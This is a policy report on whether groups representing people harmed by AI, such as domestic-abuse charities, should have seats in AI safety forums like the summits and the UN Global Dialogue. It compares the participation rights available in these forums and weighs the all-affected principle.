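# Should groups representing affected communities have seats in AI safety governance forums?

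## The forums, the groups and how the dispute began

AI safety governance means deciding which dangers from artificial intelligence call for action and what governments and companies will do about them. Much of this happens at international summits, in United Nations meetings and in the groups that draft treaties and codes. Governments convene most of these gatherings, and the companies that build AI regularly attend. Since 2023, trade unions, digital-rights groups and women's-rights organisations have argued that people harmed by AI, or organisations working on their behalf, should also take part.

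In this report, a forum is any meeting or body where people discuss, draft or agree AI safety policy. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Civil society means organisations that belong neither to government nor to business, such as charities, unions and campaign groups. An affected community consists of people who bear a harm from AI or run a particular risk of it, and an affected-group organisation is a civil-society body that serves such a community, campaigns for it or consists of its members. A domestic-abuse charity is an affected-group organisation, while a think tank that studies AI law is usually just a civil-society organisation. Campaigners often ask for both kinds to be included, but a forum could admit a dozen think tanks without hearing from anyone who works with victims.

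### The AI summits

The best-known forum is a series of summits that began in Britain in 2023 and has a new host each time. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) credits the early meetings with a joint declaration by governments, a set of safety commitments by companies and an international scientific report on advanced AI. It also describes the series as improvised and says that organisers still needed, among other things, a regular process for choosing participants. Almost everything the summits produce is voluntary, and a company that breaks a summit commitment faces embarrassment but no legal penalty.

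The first AI safety summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. According to *First AI Safety Summit*, a notice on the website of Britain's AI Security Institute, leaders and companies agreed that the risks of advanced AI were significant and that testing was important. South Korea and Britain co-hosted the second summit in Seoul in May 2024. Companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments there, and governments agreed to link their AI safety institutes in a network.

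The tone changed in Paris in February 2025. ARTICLE 19, an organisation that defends freedom of expression, complained in its commentary *AI Summit* that discussion of risks was largely absent and that the prevailing message was that more AI is better. The United States did not sign the closing statement.

It did endorse the next one, in New Delhi in February 2026, and so did China. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) initially counted 86 countries and two international organisations as endorsers, and found no concrete commitments in the text. The Indian government's magazine, New India Samachar (2026), later gave the total as 91. Nolan's *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reports that companies made two separate promises there, to publish anonymised figures on how people use their systems and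 to test those systems better in under-represented languages and cultures. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with catastrophic risks from AI, told Nolan that delegates had urgently discussed child safety, national security and loss of control in the corridors, but that none of this reached the official outcome. Many campaigners on present harms had the same grievance.

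The fifth summit will take place in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027 under the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust". *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), an announcement by the Swiss communications office BAKOM, lists civil society among the intended participants and mentions consultations beforehand.

### The other forums

The UN General Assembly created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance so that governments and others could discuss cooperation and compare what they have learned. It first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with El Salvador and Estonia as co-chairs, and a second session is to follow in New York. A group of experts, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, assesses the evidence alongside it. The Dialogue does not make law. It produces a summary written by the co-chairs, so participants compete over what the summary will mention.

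Drafting bodies in Europe work on texts with more legal force than summit declarations. Digital Watch's *AI governance efforts centre on human rights* names two binding frameworks, the European Union's AI Act and the Framework Convention on AI of the Council of Europe, a separate human-rights organisation with a wider membership than the EU. State delegations negotiated the convention in a committee. For the AI Act, the European Commission had independent experts write a code of practice, which explains how makers of general-purpose models can meet their duties. Wording agreed in these bodies can become an obligation that a court or regulator enforces, which has not happened with any summit declaration so far.

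Governments also run AI safety and security institutes, which test advanced models. Britain and the United States announced theirs around the time of the Bletchley summit, and Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in 2025. The institutes are more workplaces than forums, but their staff decide which dangers to test for.

The last category is accords between a government and companies. On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump released the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's preferred name for AI. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. It describes a one-page document that relies on the industry to police itself, with outside evaluators and independent board oversight among its "four layers of controls and auditing". *Trump,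 AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Trump's meeting with the technology executives began as a closed-door lunch. The companies promised to work with independent auditors, who would check whether AI systems behave as their designers intended, and to try to keep their tools from hacking other systems. These promises concern malfunction, but a man who uses an image generator to humiliate a former partner may be using a tool that works exactly as designed. Trump also said he was considering a ten-person board to police the safety of AI tools, but did not say who might sit on it.

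### Why AI concerns a domestic-abuse charity

Refuge is a British charity that supports women who experience domestic abuse. It points them to the National Domestic Abuse Helpline, runs a website on staying safe with technology, and does research and advocacy. Part of its work concerns technology-facilitated abuse, the use of technology, including AI tools, to control, stalk, threaten or humiliate someone, often a partner or former partner. An abuser might read a woman's messages through a shared account or follow her car with a tracker.

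AI gives abusers more ways to cause harm. *Amidst the excitement for AI innovation* (Bruckmayer, 2023), an article by Refuge's research lead, describes how. It appeared on the charity's website the day the Bletchley summit opened and focuses mainly on sexual deepfakes, which are realistic sexual images or videos of a real person, made or altered with AI without that person's consent. Public debate about deepfakes had centred on elections, fraud and national security, but Bruckmayer wrote that the most common kind on the internet was sexual images of women who had not consented. Abusive men can use such images to control, isolate and shame. Victims may lose work, withdraw from life online and fear stalking or assault, especially when the images circulate with their contact details.

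Her second concern was that police and support services had begun to use algorithms to estimate how much danger a victim is in. Bruckmayer pointed to cases reported from Spain in which an algorithm had rated the risk too low and the woman went without protection. She was also sceptical of apps marketed to survivors, since many of them put most of the responsibility for staying safe on the woman and little on the police, the technology companies or the abuser.

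Most of this came from earlier academic research and press reports. The article gives no count of deepfake cases among the women Refuge supports. Its one figure from Refuge's own analysis is that only 4 per cent of reported cases of sharing intimate images, or threatening to, had led to a charge. That figure covers intimate images of every kind, perhaps few of which involved AI, but it is relevant to how much a new offence can achieve by itself. Britain had just created one in the Online Safety Act, which became law on 26 October 2023 and made it a crime to share altered intimate images or threaten to do so.

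### The autumn of 2023

Free Press' *Digital-Justice and Human-Rights Experts from Across the Globe Raise Concerns* (2023) announced an open letter that sixteen women and nonbinary experts, many from the Global South, wrote in May 2023. They objected that journalists relied on wealthy white men from North America and Western Europe to explain the dangers of AI, and they urged the media and policymakers to turn to the communities that AI harms most.

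On 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit opened, more than 100 organisations, experts and campaigners made this complaint about it in an open letter to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak. Three British bodies organised the letter: the TUC, a federation that includes most of the country's large trade unions; Connected by Data, which campaigns for communities to have a say over data and AI; and Open Rights Group, which defends privacy and free expression online. The signatories included union confederations from Britain, Europe and the United States, Amnesty International, Liberty, Privacy International, Mozilla, the AI Now Institute and academics.

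The signatories called the summit a "closed door event" that dwelt on remote existential risks (threats to humanity's survival) from systems built by the same corporations that now wanted to shape the rules. They contrasted these risks with present harms: dismissal by algorithm, unfair profiling of loan applicants, biometric surveillance and discredited forms of predictive policing. In their view, the government had involved civil society in only a "selective and limited" way. They asked for a wide range of experts and the communities most exposed to harm to have a "powerful say and equal seat at the table", both at the summit and in the work to follow.

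The letter does not mention domestic abuse or sexual deepfakes, and the organisers name no domestic-abuse charity among the signatories they highlight in the TUC's notice or in Cantwell-Corn's parallel notice, *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”*. The letter focused mainly on work, surveillance and corporate power, as one would expect from a union federation and two digital-rights groups. The three organisers were also due to speak at the AI and Society Forum, a separate event in London on 31 October, before the official summit began.

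Refuge's article appeared two days after the letter, but its requests were different. Bruckmayer welcomed the summit's attention to safety and risk. She wrote that protecting women and girls "must be central to the government's agenda", and that the government must hold perpetrators to account. Refuge did not ask in the article for a seat at Bletchley, for itself or for survivors, or object that it had none. Ministers could in principle have met all of its requests without inviting any charities, by changing the law, funding the police properly and pressing the companies. Much of the dispute is about whether they would have done so without anyone in the room to remind them.

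### Who makes the demand now

Both texts are now three years old, and larger coalitions have taken up the demand, directing it mainly at the United Nations. One is the Gender in Digital Coalition, a global network that dates from 2023. According to CADE's *Gender in Digital Coalition publishes principles for inclusive AI governance*, its members include international organisations as well as civil-society and advocacy groups, so it does not consist only of affected groups. The coalition's *Feminist Guiding Principles and Commitments for Global AI Governance* (2026), published in July in time for the first UN Dialogue, argues that AI disproportionately harms women, girls and gender-diverse people while the institutions that govern AI under-represent them. It calls on governments to put gender equality at the centre of those institutions and their decisions.

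One of the coalition's members, the Alliance for Universal Digital Rights (AUDRi), gave more detail. Its *Centering gender equality in AI* (2026) lists speaking rights for civil society in plenary sessions and expert panels, guaranteed representation for feminist organisations and those of the "Global Majority" (roughly, the world outside Europe and North America), a review of documents with civil society before publication, and a speaking order that puts affected communities first. The coalition went further at a UN forum on 6 July. The session record, the Gender in Digital Coalition's *Measuring what matters* (2026), proposes that countries track the share of women in decision-making roles in their AI authorities, excluding advisory roles. A woman in such a post need not represent any organisation of victims, so this proposal is more about who holds posts in public bodies than about seats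 for outside groups.

The other main text of 2026 is an open letter from MAP-AI (2026), short for Multistakeholder Approaches to Participation in AI Governance. The Centre for Communication Governance at National Law University Delhi runs the project with the Global Network Initiative, which works on human rights in the technology sector. The letter appeared on 2 October, three days after the White House accord, with endorsements from 80 organisations and individuals. In it, MAP-AI welcomes the recent warnings from AI company leaders and employees, but asks that they reinforce, rather than displace, attention to long-documented harms such as discrimination, surveillance and the exploitation of data workers. Under one heading, it tells governments not to let urgency stand in the way of inclusivity. MAP-AI wants governments to make AI law through open, democratic processes with "non-company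 stakeholders deeply involved", partly to guard against regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. It wants the UN Dialogue and the scientific panel to build agreement on a baseline of issues, and the Geneva summit to hold companies and states to their promises. It does not want a comprehensive treaty or a single global regulator.

The category "non-company stakeholders" includes both law professors and survivors' groups, so a forum could fully satisfy MAP-AI while leaving much of AUDRi's list unmet.

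### The question and the main positions

Whether groups representing affected communities should have seats is therefore several questions. The groups are affected-group organisations, such as Refuge or an association of women targeted by deepfakes, as distinct from civil society at large. The forums range from a two-day summit that ends in a declaration to a committee whose text will bind states, and they include private meetings between a president and six companies. A seat is a recognised right to take part, which may mean only attending or may extend to speaking, proposing agenda items, drafting text and voting. Someone can, without contradiction, want survivors' organisations to speak in the UN Dialogue and oppose giving them a vote in a treaty committee.

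Supporters of seats say they are fair because everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it, which philosophers call the all-affected principle. They also argue that people who work with victims may see harms that engineers and officials miss, and many add that a forum will define safety around the worries of whoever is present. Opponents answer that governments already represent these citizens, that an organisation may not speak for the people it names, and that talks on catastrophic risks from frontier AI need technical expertise and few enough participants to reach agreement. Some people who want strong protection for victims would seek it from national law, the police and regulators, and regard a seat at a summit as a distraction. Others favour inclusion but fear tokenism, in which groups are present for appearance's sake and have no effect on decisions. The Geneva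 Graduate Institute's commentary *The design of the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) rejects the choice between a universal UN forum and an efficient small club, and argues that how organisers run the conversation matters more than how many people take part. The present US administration doubts the value of the global forums themselves. Its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, rejected centralised oversight of AI in his New Delhi speech, as Nolan reported, and the accord that followed in September left the companies to police themselves.

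## What a seat is: from attending to voting

When campaigners ask for "a seat at the table", as they usually do, they could mean any of at least seven rights that a forum can grant. Suppose governments are preparing a declaration on AI safety, and Refuge, the domestic-abuse charity, wants it to cover sexual deepfakes. The right to attend would let Refuge's staff hear the debate and talk to officials in the breaks. The right to speak would let them explain the harm to the whole meeting. If they could see drafts, they might notice that a paragraph on deepfakes mentions only elections and fraud while there was still time to change it. The right to propose agenda items would let them raise the subject at a meeting whose organisers had not thought of it. Drafting rights would let them put forward the missing words. With a vote, they could help decide whether the declaration was adopted, and with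 a power to block, they could stop it.

Having a vote is different from being able to block a decision. A member with one vote among fifty can rarely stop anything, but in a forum that works by consensus, a single objector may stop a text without a vote. It also matters who grants the right to take part and for how long. An organisation invited to a summit by its host has no right to an invitation from the next host.

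### Arnstein's ladder

The best-known scale of participation is the eight-rung ladder in *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969) by Sherry Arnstein, who had advised the US housing department on involving residents in its programmes. Arnstein did not count the lowest two rungs, manipulation and therapy, as participation. On these rungs, officials use meetings to win people over or correct their attitudes. She called the next three (informing, consultation and placation) degrees of tokenism, because people may hear and be heard but cannot make anyone act on what they say. People hold a share of the decision only on the top three rungs (partnership, delegated power and citizen control).

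Two of Arnstein's observations apply well to AI forums. She complained that officials who merely consult people tend to measure participation by how many come to meetings or fill in questionnaires. She also held that a vote doesn't guarantee power, and she put some board members with full voting rights on the "placation" rung of her ladder because officials could pick a few poor residents for a board and then outvote them.

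In other respects the ladder fits international forums badly. Arnstein was writing about residents of poor American neighbourhoods dealing with a city hall that held the money and the authority. At the UN, government officials also claim to represent the people affected, often on behalf of an elected government. Hardly anyone wants a charity to control a treaty negotiation, so the top rung is a poor ideal. The ladder also has no obvious place for technology companies. They too come from outside government, but their products are the subject of the meeting and their chief executives can often meet heads of government privately.

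Some forums also make no decisions. Nobody votes in the UN Dialogue, not even governments, so much of the power there lies with whoever writes the summary. Organisations do not gain rights in a fixed order either. An organisation may help to draft a text it cannot vote on, or vote on a text that others wrote in private. It is therefore more useful to ask about each right separately than to place a whole forum on one rung of a ladder.

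### New Delhi: 600,000 participants and a closed day

The AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026 recorded about 600,000 participants. *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026) compares this with just over 1,000 in Paris and 100 at Bletchley, the first summit. By headcount, New Delhi was by far the most inclusive of the three. It was also the first in the series that people could attend without an invitation.

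Organisations had more than the right to attend. *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* (Hickok, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) describes the working groups and expert groups that the Indian government set up ahead of the summit, and the outside bodies' events that it accredited. Some civil-society sessions were part of the main programme. Hickok, Mohan and their two colleagues work for the two organisations behind MAP-AI, and their own side event drew more than 400 people.

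Civil society had less access when the most powerful guests were present. According to Hickok and colleagues, the organisers did not permit civil society to attend on the day Prime Minister Narendra Modi spoke, when heads of state and senior executives were there. Alanoca and Okolo, citing Alondra Nelson, a former head of the White House science office, make the slightly weaker claim that organisers kept civil-society organisations out of the main discussions on the fourth day, when the chief executives of the large technology companies attended. Nelson made the point on the summit's only all-women panel, which met in a distant room for the last session of the last day. She also noted that the summit's dates clashed with the Lunar New Year and the start of Ramadan.

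Earlier summits had the same division, though security might explain some of the restrictions on a day with heads of state. A month before the New Delhi summit, the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry's power, wrote that hosts had consistently set aside the second day of these summits for closed talks between governments and companies, with very few civil-society participants. The Paris summit had a steering committee and working groups with outside members, but Hickok and colleagues judge that these had an uneven effect and say that access to the main summit was restricted.

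Hickok and colleagues call the result a "participation paradox", in which organisers increasingly invite civil society to speak but still leave it out of setting the agenda and making decisions. They add that the Indian government granted the terms of inclusion rather than negotiating them. Mozilla's *Behind the Velvet Rope* (2026) describes many of the top sessions as "reserved for the few" but is more hopeful overall because of the variety of the debates elsewhere. Both accounts can be right, since an organisation that came to meet allies or influence Indian journalists may have had an excellent week, while one that came to change the declaration had no clear procedure for doing so.

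### The UN Dialogue: an open invitation with few rights attached

Estimates of attendance at the first UN Dialogue, in July 2026, range from 2,200 to more than 4,200. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a post on an international-law blog, reports more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states and links to the United Nations' *FAQ*. The *FAQ* now lists over 3,000 participants, with delegations from 163 countries and more than 1,000 "stakeholder entities", the UN's term for organisations other than governments. The day after the Dialogue, its Estonian co-chair, Rein Tammsaar, spoke of 2,200 participants and 1,800 entities, according to the Global Network Initiative's *Report on Designing AI Governance*. The Graduate Institute describes the 4,200 as registered participants, so part of the gap is probably people who signed up but did not come. None of the figures shows how many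 participants represented an affected community.

The rules for the Dialogue are in Resolution 79/325, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). It establishes the Dialogue as a platform "involving Governments and all relevant stakeholders", with a plenary meeting for both. The president of the General Assembly appoints the co-chairs, who choose the main topics and write the summary. The resolution grants outside organisations little else, and does not entitle them to propose a topic, see the draft summary or object to it. Governments cannot veto the summary either, because nobody negotiates it. The UN presents the Dialogue as letting every country take part on an equal footing. Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance*, a guide for civil society, classes it as "partly open" and points out that an unnegotiated summary carries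 less political weight.

The second Dialogue, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, will have a more consequential task. Its co-chairs are to hold consultations among governments and agree "common understandings" on priorities for AI governance, which will feed into a wider UN review of digital policy. They must take contributions from other stakeholders into account, but the agreement is between governments. Under a July 2025 draft (United Nations, 2025), governments would have negotiated a declaration that all relevant stakeholders could then endorse. The final resolution contains no such provision. The right to endorse a finished text is weak because it does not let anyone change it, but a women's organisation could have attracted some attention by publicly refusing to sign.

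Outside groups had ways to influence the first meeting. The UN received 1,532 written submissions beforehand. Aneja and Gupta (2026) report in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* that civil society sent the largest share, but they found it unclear how far the organisers would use the suggestions. Each of the four thematic discussions also had one co-lead from a government and one from outside government. The co-leads opened the sessions and helped to settle their programmes and record the main points, which gave them some control over the agenda and text. The United Nations (2026) announced in June that the co-chairs had received 366 expressions of interest in these roles from almost 200 people and organisations. For the four non-government places, the co-chairs chose people from Yellow.ai, a company; DiploFoundation, which trains diplomats; the Partnership on AI, whose members include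 technology companies and non-profit groups; and Lawyers Hub Africa. None of the four is mainly an organisation of, or a service for, people harmed by AI.

The Association for Progressive Communications (APC), a civil-society network with 73 member organisations and 44 associates in over 60 countries, had a particularly visible part. It works on the social and political side of the internet. Its global programme director, Raman Jit Singh Chima, gave a keynote on 7 July, which APC (2026) published the next day. He told the plenary that AI's development is not inevitable and that its effects already reach vulnerable communities. According to the programme in the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, Chima spoke in a joint plenary that came after the government statements, which ran from 15:00 to 16:30, and just before the closing ceremony. A keynote that late can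 influence how the co-chairs sum up, but it can't change what the meeting discusses.

Many others never reached the room. Some could not travel because of visa problems, as the Graduate Institute reports, and those who did had to choose between overlapping events, with up to two thematic discussions at once and 59 side events. Travel support depended on voluntary contributions, and the UN lists four contributors: two German political foundations, the ASEAN Foundation and Slovakia's foreign ministry. CADE's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting* reports that non-governmental participants needed accreditation and that nobody could attend purely as an individual. A woman who had been the target of sexual deepfakes could therefore come only if an organisation sent her.

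Egriselda López, the co-chair from El Salvador, acknowledged that the voices of Indigenous peoples, environmental groups and women's groups were missing, partly because of language barriers. At a meeting on 8 July, several civil-society organisations said they had had no chance to engage, and participants described some consultations as "more monologue than dialogue". The Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), which five coalitions wrote together, asks for visa help and a way to contribute when someone cannot get the floor. It also asks that speakers receive confirmation of their place on the list and two weeks' notice if a panel's format changes. These modest requests suggest that even some people with the right to speak could not be sure of getting the chance.

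### Dublin: counting the speakers

The Irish government held the International AI Summit in Dublin on 14 October 2026, during its presidency of the Council of the European Union. The summit was about competitiveness and was not part of the series that began at Bletchley. The government's website for the event, *International AI Summit* (2026), presents trustworthy governance mainly as a competitive advantage. But the government also launched a "Dublin Declaration" on trusted, safe and sovereign AI at the summit, so it counts as a place where people discuss AI safety policy.

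Carolan (2026), in *At Ireland’s AI Summit, Tech Industry Dominates as Civil Society Sits Out*, counted 45 speaking slots on the official agenda five days before the summit. Companies and business groups held 37, European commissioners and members of the Irish government held seven, and a trade unionist held one. Civil-society organisations and academics held none. A panel on AI and patient care consisted of three pharmaceutical companies and a firm that uses AI to discover peptides, with no representative of patients or of a health authority.

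Attempts to change the programme began months earlier. In April, Deirdre Malone, director of Ireland's human rights and equality commission, wrote to the responsible department asking it to include fundamental rights. She wrote again in June to say that she had received no answer (Malone, 2026, *Human rights and Equality Considerations in the International AI Summit 2026 Programme*). In July, the Financial Services Union (2026) publicly demanded trade-union speakers, and other unions joined in. The organisers later added a representative of the Communications Workers' Union, who was to share a ten-minute slot with an employers' group. The timing suggests that public pressure worked, though the unions gained only about five minutes of speaking time and no say over the topics.

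Attending also mattered, even without a speaking slot. About 1,500 people were due to attend, by invitation, and the government did not publish the guest list. At the time, Ireland was chairing negotiations over the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU technology law that critics regard as deregulation. *Riverdance Inside, Protestors Outside at Ireland’s Big AI Branding Bash* (Carolan, 2026) describes Irish and EU officials mingling with technology executives over coffee while protesters stood outside. A group with views on the Omnibus might have gained more from half an hour in that hall than from a keynote in an emptier one. Attending is the least of the seven rights on paper, but its value depends on who else is there. A count of speaking slots doesn't capture that value, or what companies and officials say to each other in private meetings.

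### Three bodies where outsiders sit by right

The International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency that sets labour standards, has given votes to people outside government since 1919. Each member state sends four delegates to the annual conference: two from the government, one for employers and one for workers. Delegates vote individually, so a worker delegate may vote against their own country's government. Governments must choose the non-government delegates in agreement with the most representative employers' and workers' organisations, where these exist. Workers and employers together hold half the seats on the ILO's governing body, which sets the conference agenda.

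A new ILO convention needs two-thirds of the votes cast. If every delegation is complete, workers have a quarter of the votes, so they need support from governments or employers to pass a convention or block one. Workers have more influence in the committees that work on the wording, where the ILO weights votes so that governments, employers and workers count equally. But the arrangement favours established union federations. A charity for abused women could normally attend only as an observer, unless a union or government included its people in a delegation.

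The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, which finances health programmes in poorer countries, comes closer to what affected-group organisations want. Ten of its board's twenty voting members represent donors, including private companies and foundations. Of the other ten, seven represent the countries and regions that carry out the programmes, two represent non-governmental organisations, and one represents communities living with or affected by the three diseases. The communities' representative originally sat without a vote and gained one later. Each constituency selects its own representatives, so the communities' representative does not depend on a chair's invitation, unlike the UN Dialogue's co-leads.

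The board tries to reach consensus. If it fails, a decision needs two-thirds of the donor group and two-thirds of the other group. When all ten members of the other group are present, seven must agree, so four can block a decision. The communities' member and the two non-governmental members therefore need only one government to join them to block it. They have this power only because the rules count the two groups separately. In a simple majority vote of all twenty members, the three could easily be outvoted.

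UNAIDS, the joint UN programme on HIV and AIDS, has seats that fall between attending and voting. Its board includes 22 member states and five non-governmental organisations, three of them from developing countries. The organisations can speak, see the papers, present their own report to the board and, in practice, join the discussions in which members work out the wording, but they have no vote and no part in the formal decision. Since the board usually decides by consensus, the lack of a vote matters mainly when governments disagree and someone calls for one. In September 2025 the UN Secretary-General proposed closing UNAIDS by the end of 2026 and moving its work elsewhere in the UN, which would end these seats unless a successor adopted them.

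The table shows what outside groups could do in each of the six forums. The ILO entry covers worker and employer delegates, the Global Fund entry covers the communities' member, and the UNAIDS entry covers the five non-governmental organisations.

| Forum | Attend | Speak | See drafts | Propose agenda items | Draft | Vote | Block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Delhi summit | Yes, except on the leaders' day | In accredited sessions | No set right | Could offer sessions; host decided | No set right | No | No |
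| UN Dialogue | With accreditation | If on the speakers' list or programme | No set right | Written submissions; co-chairs decided | Co-leads helped record points; co-chairs wrote the summary | Nobody votes | No |
| Dublin summit | By invitation | By invitation | No set right | No set right | No set right | No | No |
| ILO conference | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, through the governing body | Yes | Yes | Only with allies |
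| Global Fund board | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only with allies |
| UNAIDS board | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | In practice | No | No |

Unlike the AI summits, the lower three have a permanent institution. Hickok and colleagues point out that the summit series has no secretariat and no rules that carry over from one host to the next. Switzerland could give survivors' organisations excellent terms in Geneva in 2027, and the next host could drop those terms. The UN Dialogue is better placed, because the General Assembly can amend its resolution and will have a chance to do so at the review in its 2027–28 session. The three boards also have specific matters to decide, such as a budget or a convention. An ILO-style vote would mean little at a conference that produces only a chairs' summary.

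### Which right an argument supports

Many arguments for giving a group a seat support only some of the rights that can come with it. Suppose the argument for including Refuge is that its staff know how abusers use AI. That is a good reason to let them speak and a better reason to show them drafts, because experts can often find the fault in a paragraph more easily than they can explain a whole field in three minutes. It is not a reason to give them a vote, because voting adds nothing to what the other members know.

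If the complaint is that a forum ignores sexual deepfakes, the useful right is to propose agenda items. Dublin's trade unionist received a place on the programme after others had chosen its topics, and Malone's letters asking for a new topic brought no result for months. If the worry is secret deals between governments and companies, attendance could address it, but so could simply publishing the papers and the guest list, which would help people who could never afford the journey. Only the claim that affected people are entitled to a share of the decision leads naturally to a vote, and it has to answer the objection that voters never chose these organisations.

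Objections also apply only to particular rights. The objection that unelected groups should not bind states is an argument against giving them votes and vetoes, but not against letting them comment on a draft. The worry that a negotiation with too many speakers will never finish is a reason to limit speaking time, but written comments take up no time in the room. Opponents sometimes use the case against a vote to refuse every form of participation, and campaigners sometimes accept an invitation to a panel as though it met a demand for influence. AUDRi avoided this by asking separately for speaking rights and for a review of documents, since an organiser can grant either one without the other.

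Headcounts are a poor measure of these rights, since they record the first and, at best, the second. Tracing a particular request to the final text is more informative. For instance, the five civil-society coalitions asked the UN Dialogue's co-chairs to address in their summary how AI's harms differ by gender, age and disability, among other characteristics. The UN's list of the summary's four areas of agreement singles out only children for protection. The list is short, and the full summary may mention other groups. A mention of women would not prove that the coalitions had caused it, since governments raise the subject too, but it would be some evidence about influence, unlike the difference between 2,200 and 4,200 participants.

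## Who counts as affected, and does being affected earn a say?

The fairness case for giving affected groups a seat has four premises:

1. People should have a say in decisions that significantly affect their interests.
2. AI safety forums make such decisions.
3. Existing channels, mainly national governments, do not give the people affected an adequate say.
4. Seats for affected-group organisations would give them one.

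If all four premises are true, it is unfair to exclude the organisations, even when including them would not have changed the forum's decisions. The fourth premise depends mostly on whether an organisation may speak for the people it names, which matters here only if the other three are true.

### Whom a decision affects

The first premise is a version of the all-affected principle. Fung and Gray, in *The All-Affected Principle*, trace the idea to a maxim in Justinian's code of Roman law that what touches all alike needs the approval of all. In 1970, the political scientist Robert Dahl gave it a modern form, that everyone affected by a government's decisions should have the right to participate in that government. Dahl thought this was probably the best general principle of inclusion anyone would find, but he also listed reasons to doubt it. One was a friend's half-serious remark that Latin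 Americans should take part in United States elections because the results matter so much to them.

It is hard to work out whom a decision affects. The philosopher Robert Goodin argued in 2007 that the obvious test, asking whose situation the decision changes, fails. Lagerspetz (2015), in *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*, sets out the argument. Suppose a summit is deciding whether its declaration should cover sexual deepfakes. Covering them may change something for the women in the images. Leaving them out changes nothing for those women, so by this test they were unaffected and had no claim to take part. The forum could therefore cancel their claim by deciding against them, and nobody could know who should have taken part until the decision was made.

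Goodin's solution was to include everyone whom any possible outcome might affect. But the time and money a forum spends on deepfakes could have gone to almost any other problem, so almost everyone has an interest in how the forum spends them. Goodin accepted that his solution would give "virtually everyone a vote on virtually everything virtually everywhere in the world". He conceded that this was impractical and proposed looking for the nearest feasible arrangement. Lagerspetz, a critic, replies that people turned to the principle to learn where to draw boundaries, and an ideal without boundaries cannot help them. Taken strictly, the principle gives no reason to offer Refuge a seat at an AI summit but not a chess federation.

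One way to narrow the principle is to count only important interests. In *Subjection, Interaction, Power, and Domination* (Fung and Gray, 2024), an essay collection, Mark Warren discusses Robert Nozick's example of several people who want to marry a woman who loves someone else. Her choice affects them all, but none of them is entitled to a say in it. Warren would limit the principle to what people need to develop their abilities and direct their own lives. Sexual deepfakes clearly threaten those interests, since they can drive a woman out of her job or off the internet. A man who would lose the amusement of making them is also affected, but that interest doesn't count under Warren's test.

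Lagerspetz takes it as obvious that only harm can create a claim to participate, but Bengtson (2021), in *The All-Affected Principle and the Question of Asymmetry*, defends the claims of people who stand to benefit. If Bengtson is right, patients who hope for AI-designed drugs have a claim to be at a safety summit, and campaigners cannot dismiss the companies' claim merely because the companies expect to profit.

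### More say for people with more at stake

Another response to Goodin's result is to give everyone with an interest some say, and more say to those with more to lose or gain. *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes* (Angell and Huseby, 2020) illustrates this with three voters and three proposals. The first proposal matters a great deal to A, who supports it, and very little to B and C, who oppose it. The second matters in the same way to B, and the third to C. With equal votes, each voter loses two to one on the proposal she cares about most. The result changes if each person's vote is weighted by her share of the total stake. If the first proposal matters ten times as much to A as to each of the others, she has ten of the twelve votes and it passes, as do the other two.

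Wealth is an awkward case for this scheme, because a company might gain or lose billions of dollars from a rule about image generators. Angell and Huseby answer that a large sum of money is not necessarily a strong interest, and that autonomy matters more to people who have little of it. That seems reasonable, but somebody still has to compare a company's lost revenue with a woman's fear of going online, and the forum's members are often arguing about that comparison.

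Warren rejects weighted votes for a different reason. Citizens regard equal votes as public recognition of their equal worth, and would see unequal votes as creating classes of citizen. He would keep votes equal and let people with more at stake have more influence by other means, as parents do through a school's parent-teacher association. This suits AI forums well because few outside groups have a vote there. For example, organisers could send survivors' groups the draft paragraphs on deepfakes and give them longer to comment.

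### Only those whom the rules bind

The main rival is the all-subjected principle, which gives a say only to the people a decision binds, such as those who must obey a law. Lagerspetz finds the principle in Olympe de Gouges's argument, made during the French Revolution, that if women could be sent to the scaffold, they should also be able to enter the Legislative Assembly. It is easier to apply than its rival because it is usually possible to list the people a law will bind before anyone votes on it.

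The principle that only those bound by a rule should have a say in it has odd results in AI governance. A summit declaration binds nobody, so nobody would have a claim to help write it. The EU's AI Act is binding, but its duties on general-purpose models fall on the companies that make them. Read narrowly, the principle would give the maker of an image generator a say in the rules for it, while the women in the images would have a say only as citizens of a member state.

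The all-subjected principle also extends beyond national borders. Goodin, in his chapter of Fung and Gray's collection, points out that states claim the right to prosecute foreigners abroad for offences such as counterfeiting their currency, so the principle would require giving those foreigners a vote on those laws. Goodin and Arrhenius (2024), in *Enfranchising all subjected*, find serious difficulties even in the best version of the principle and suggest treating it as one part of the all-affected principle.

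### Why should being affected count at all?

Bengtson and Lippert-Rasmussen (2021), in *Why the all-affected principle is groundless*, ask why being affected by a decision should give someone a right to help make it. They find three answers in the literature: that participation protects people's interests, that it lets them govern themselves, and that it improves their welfare. They add two of their own, fairness and equal relations between people. In their view all five fail, which is a reason to withhold belief in the principle until someone finds a better justification.

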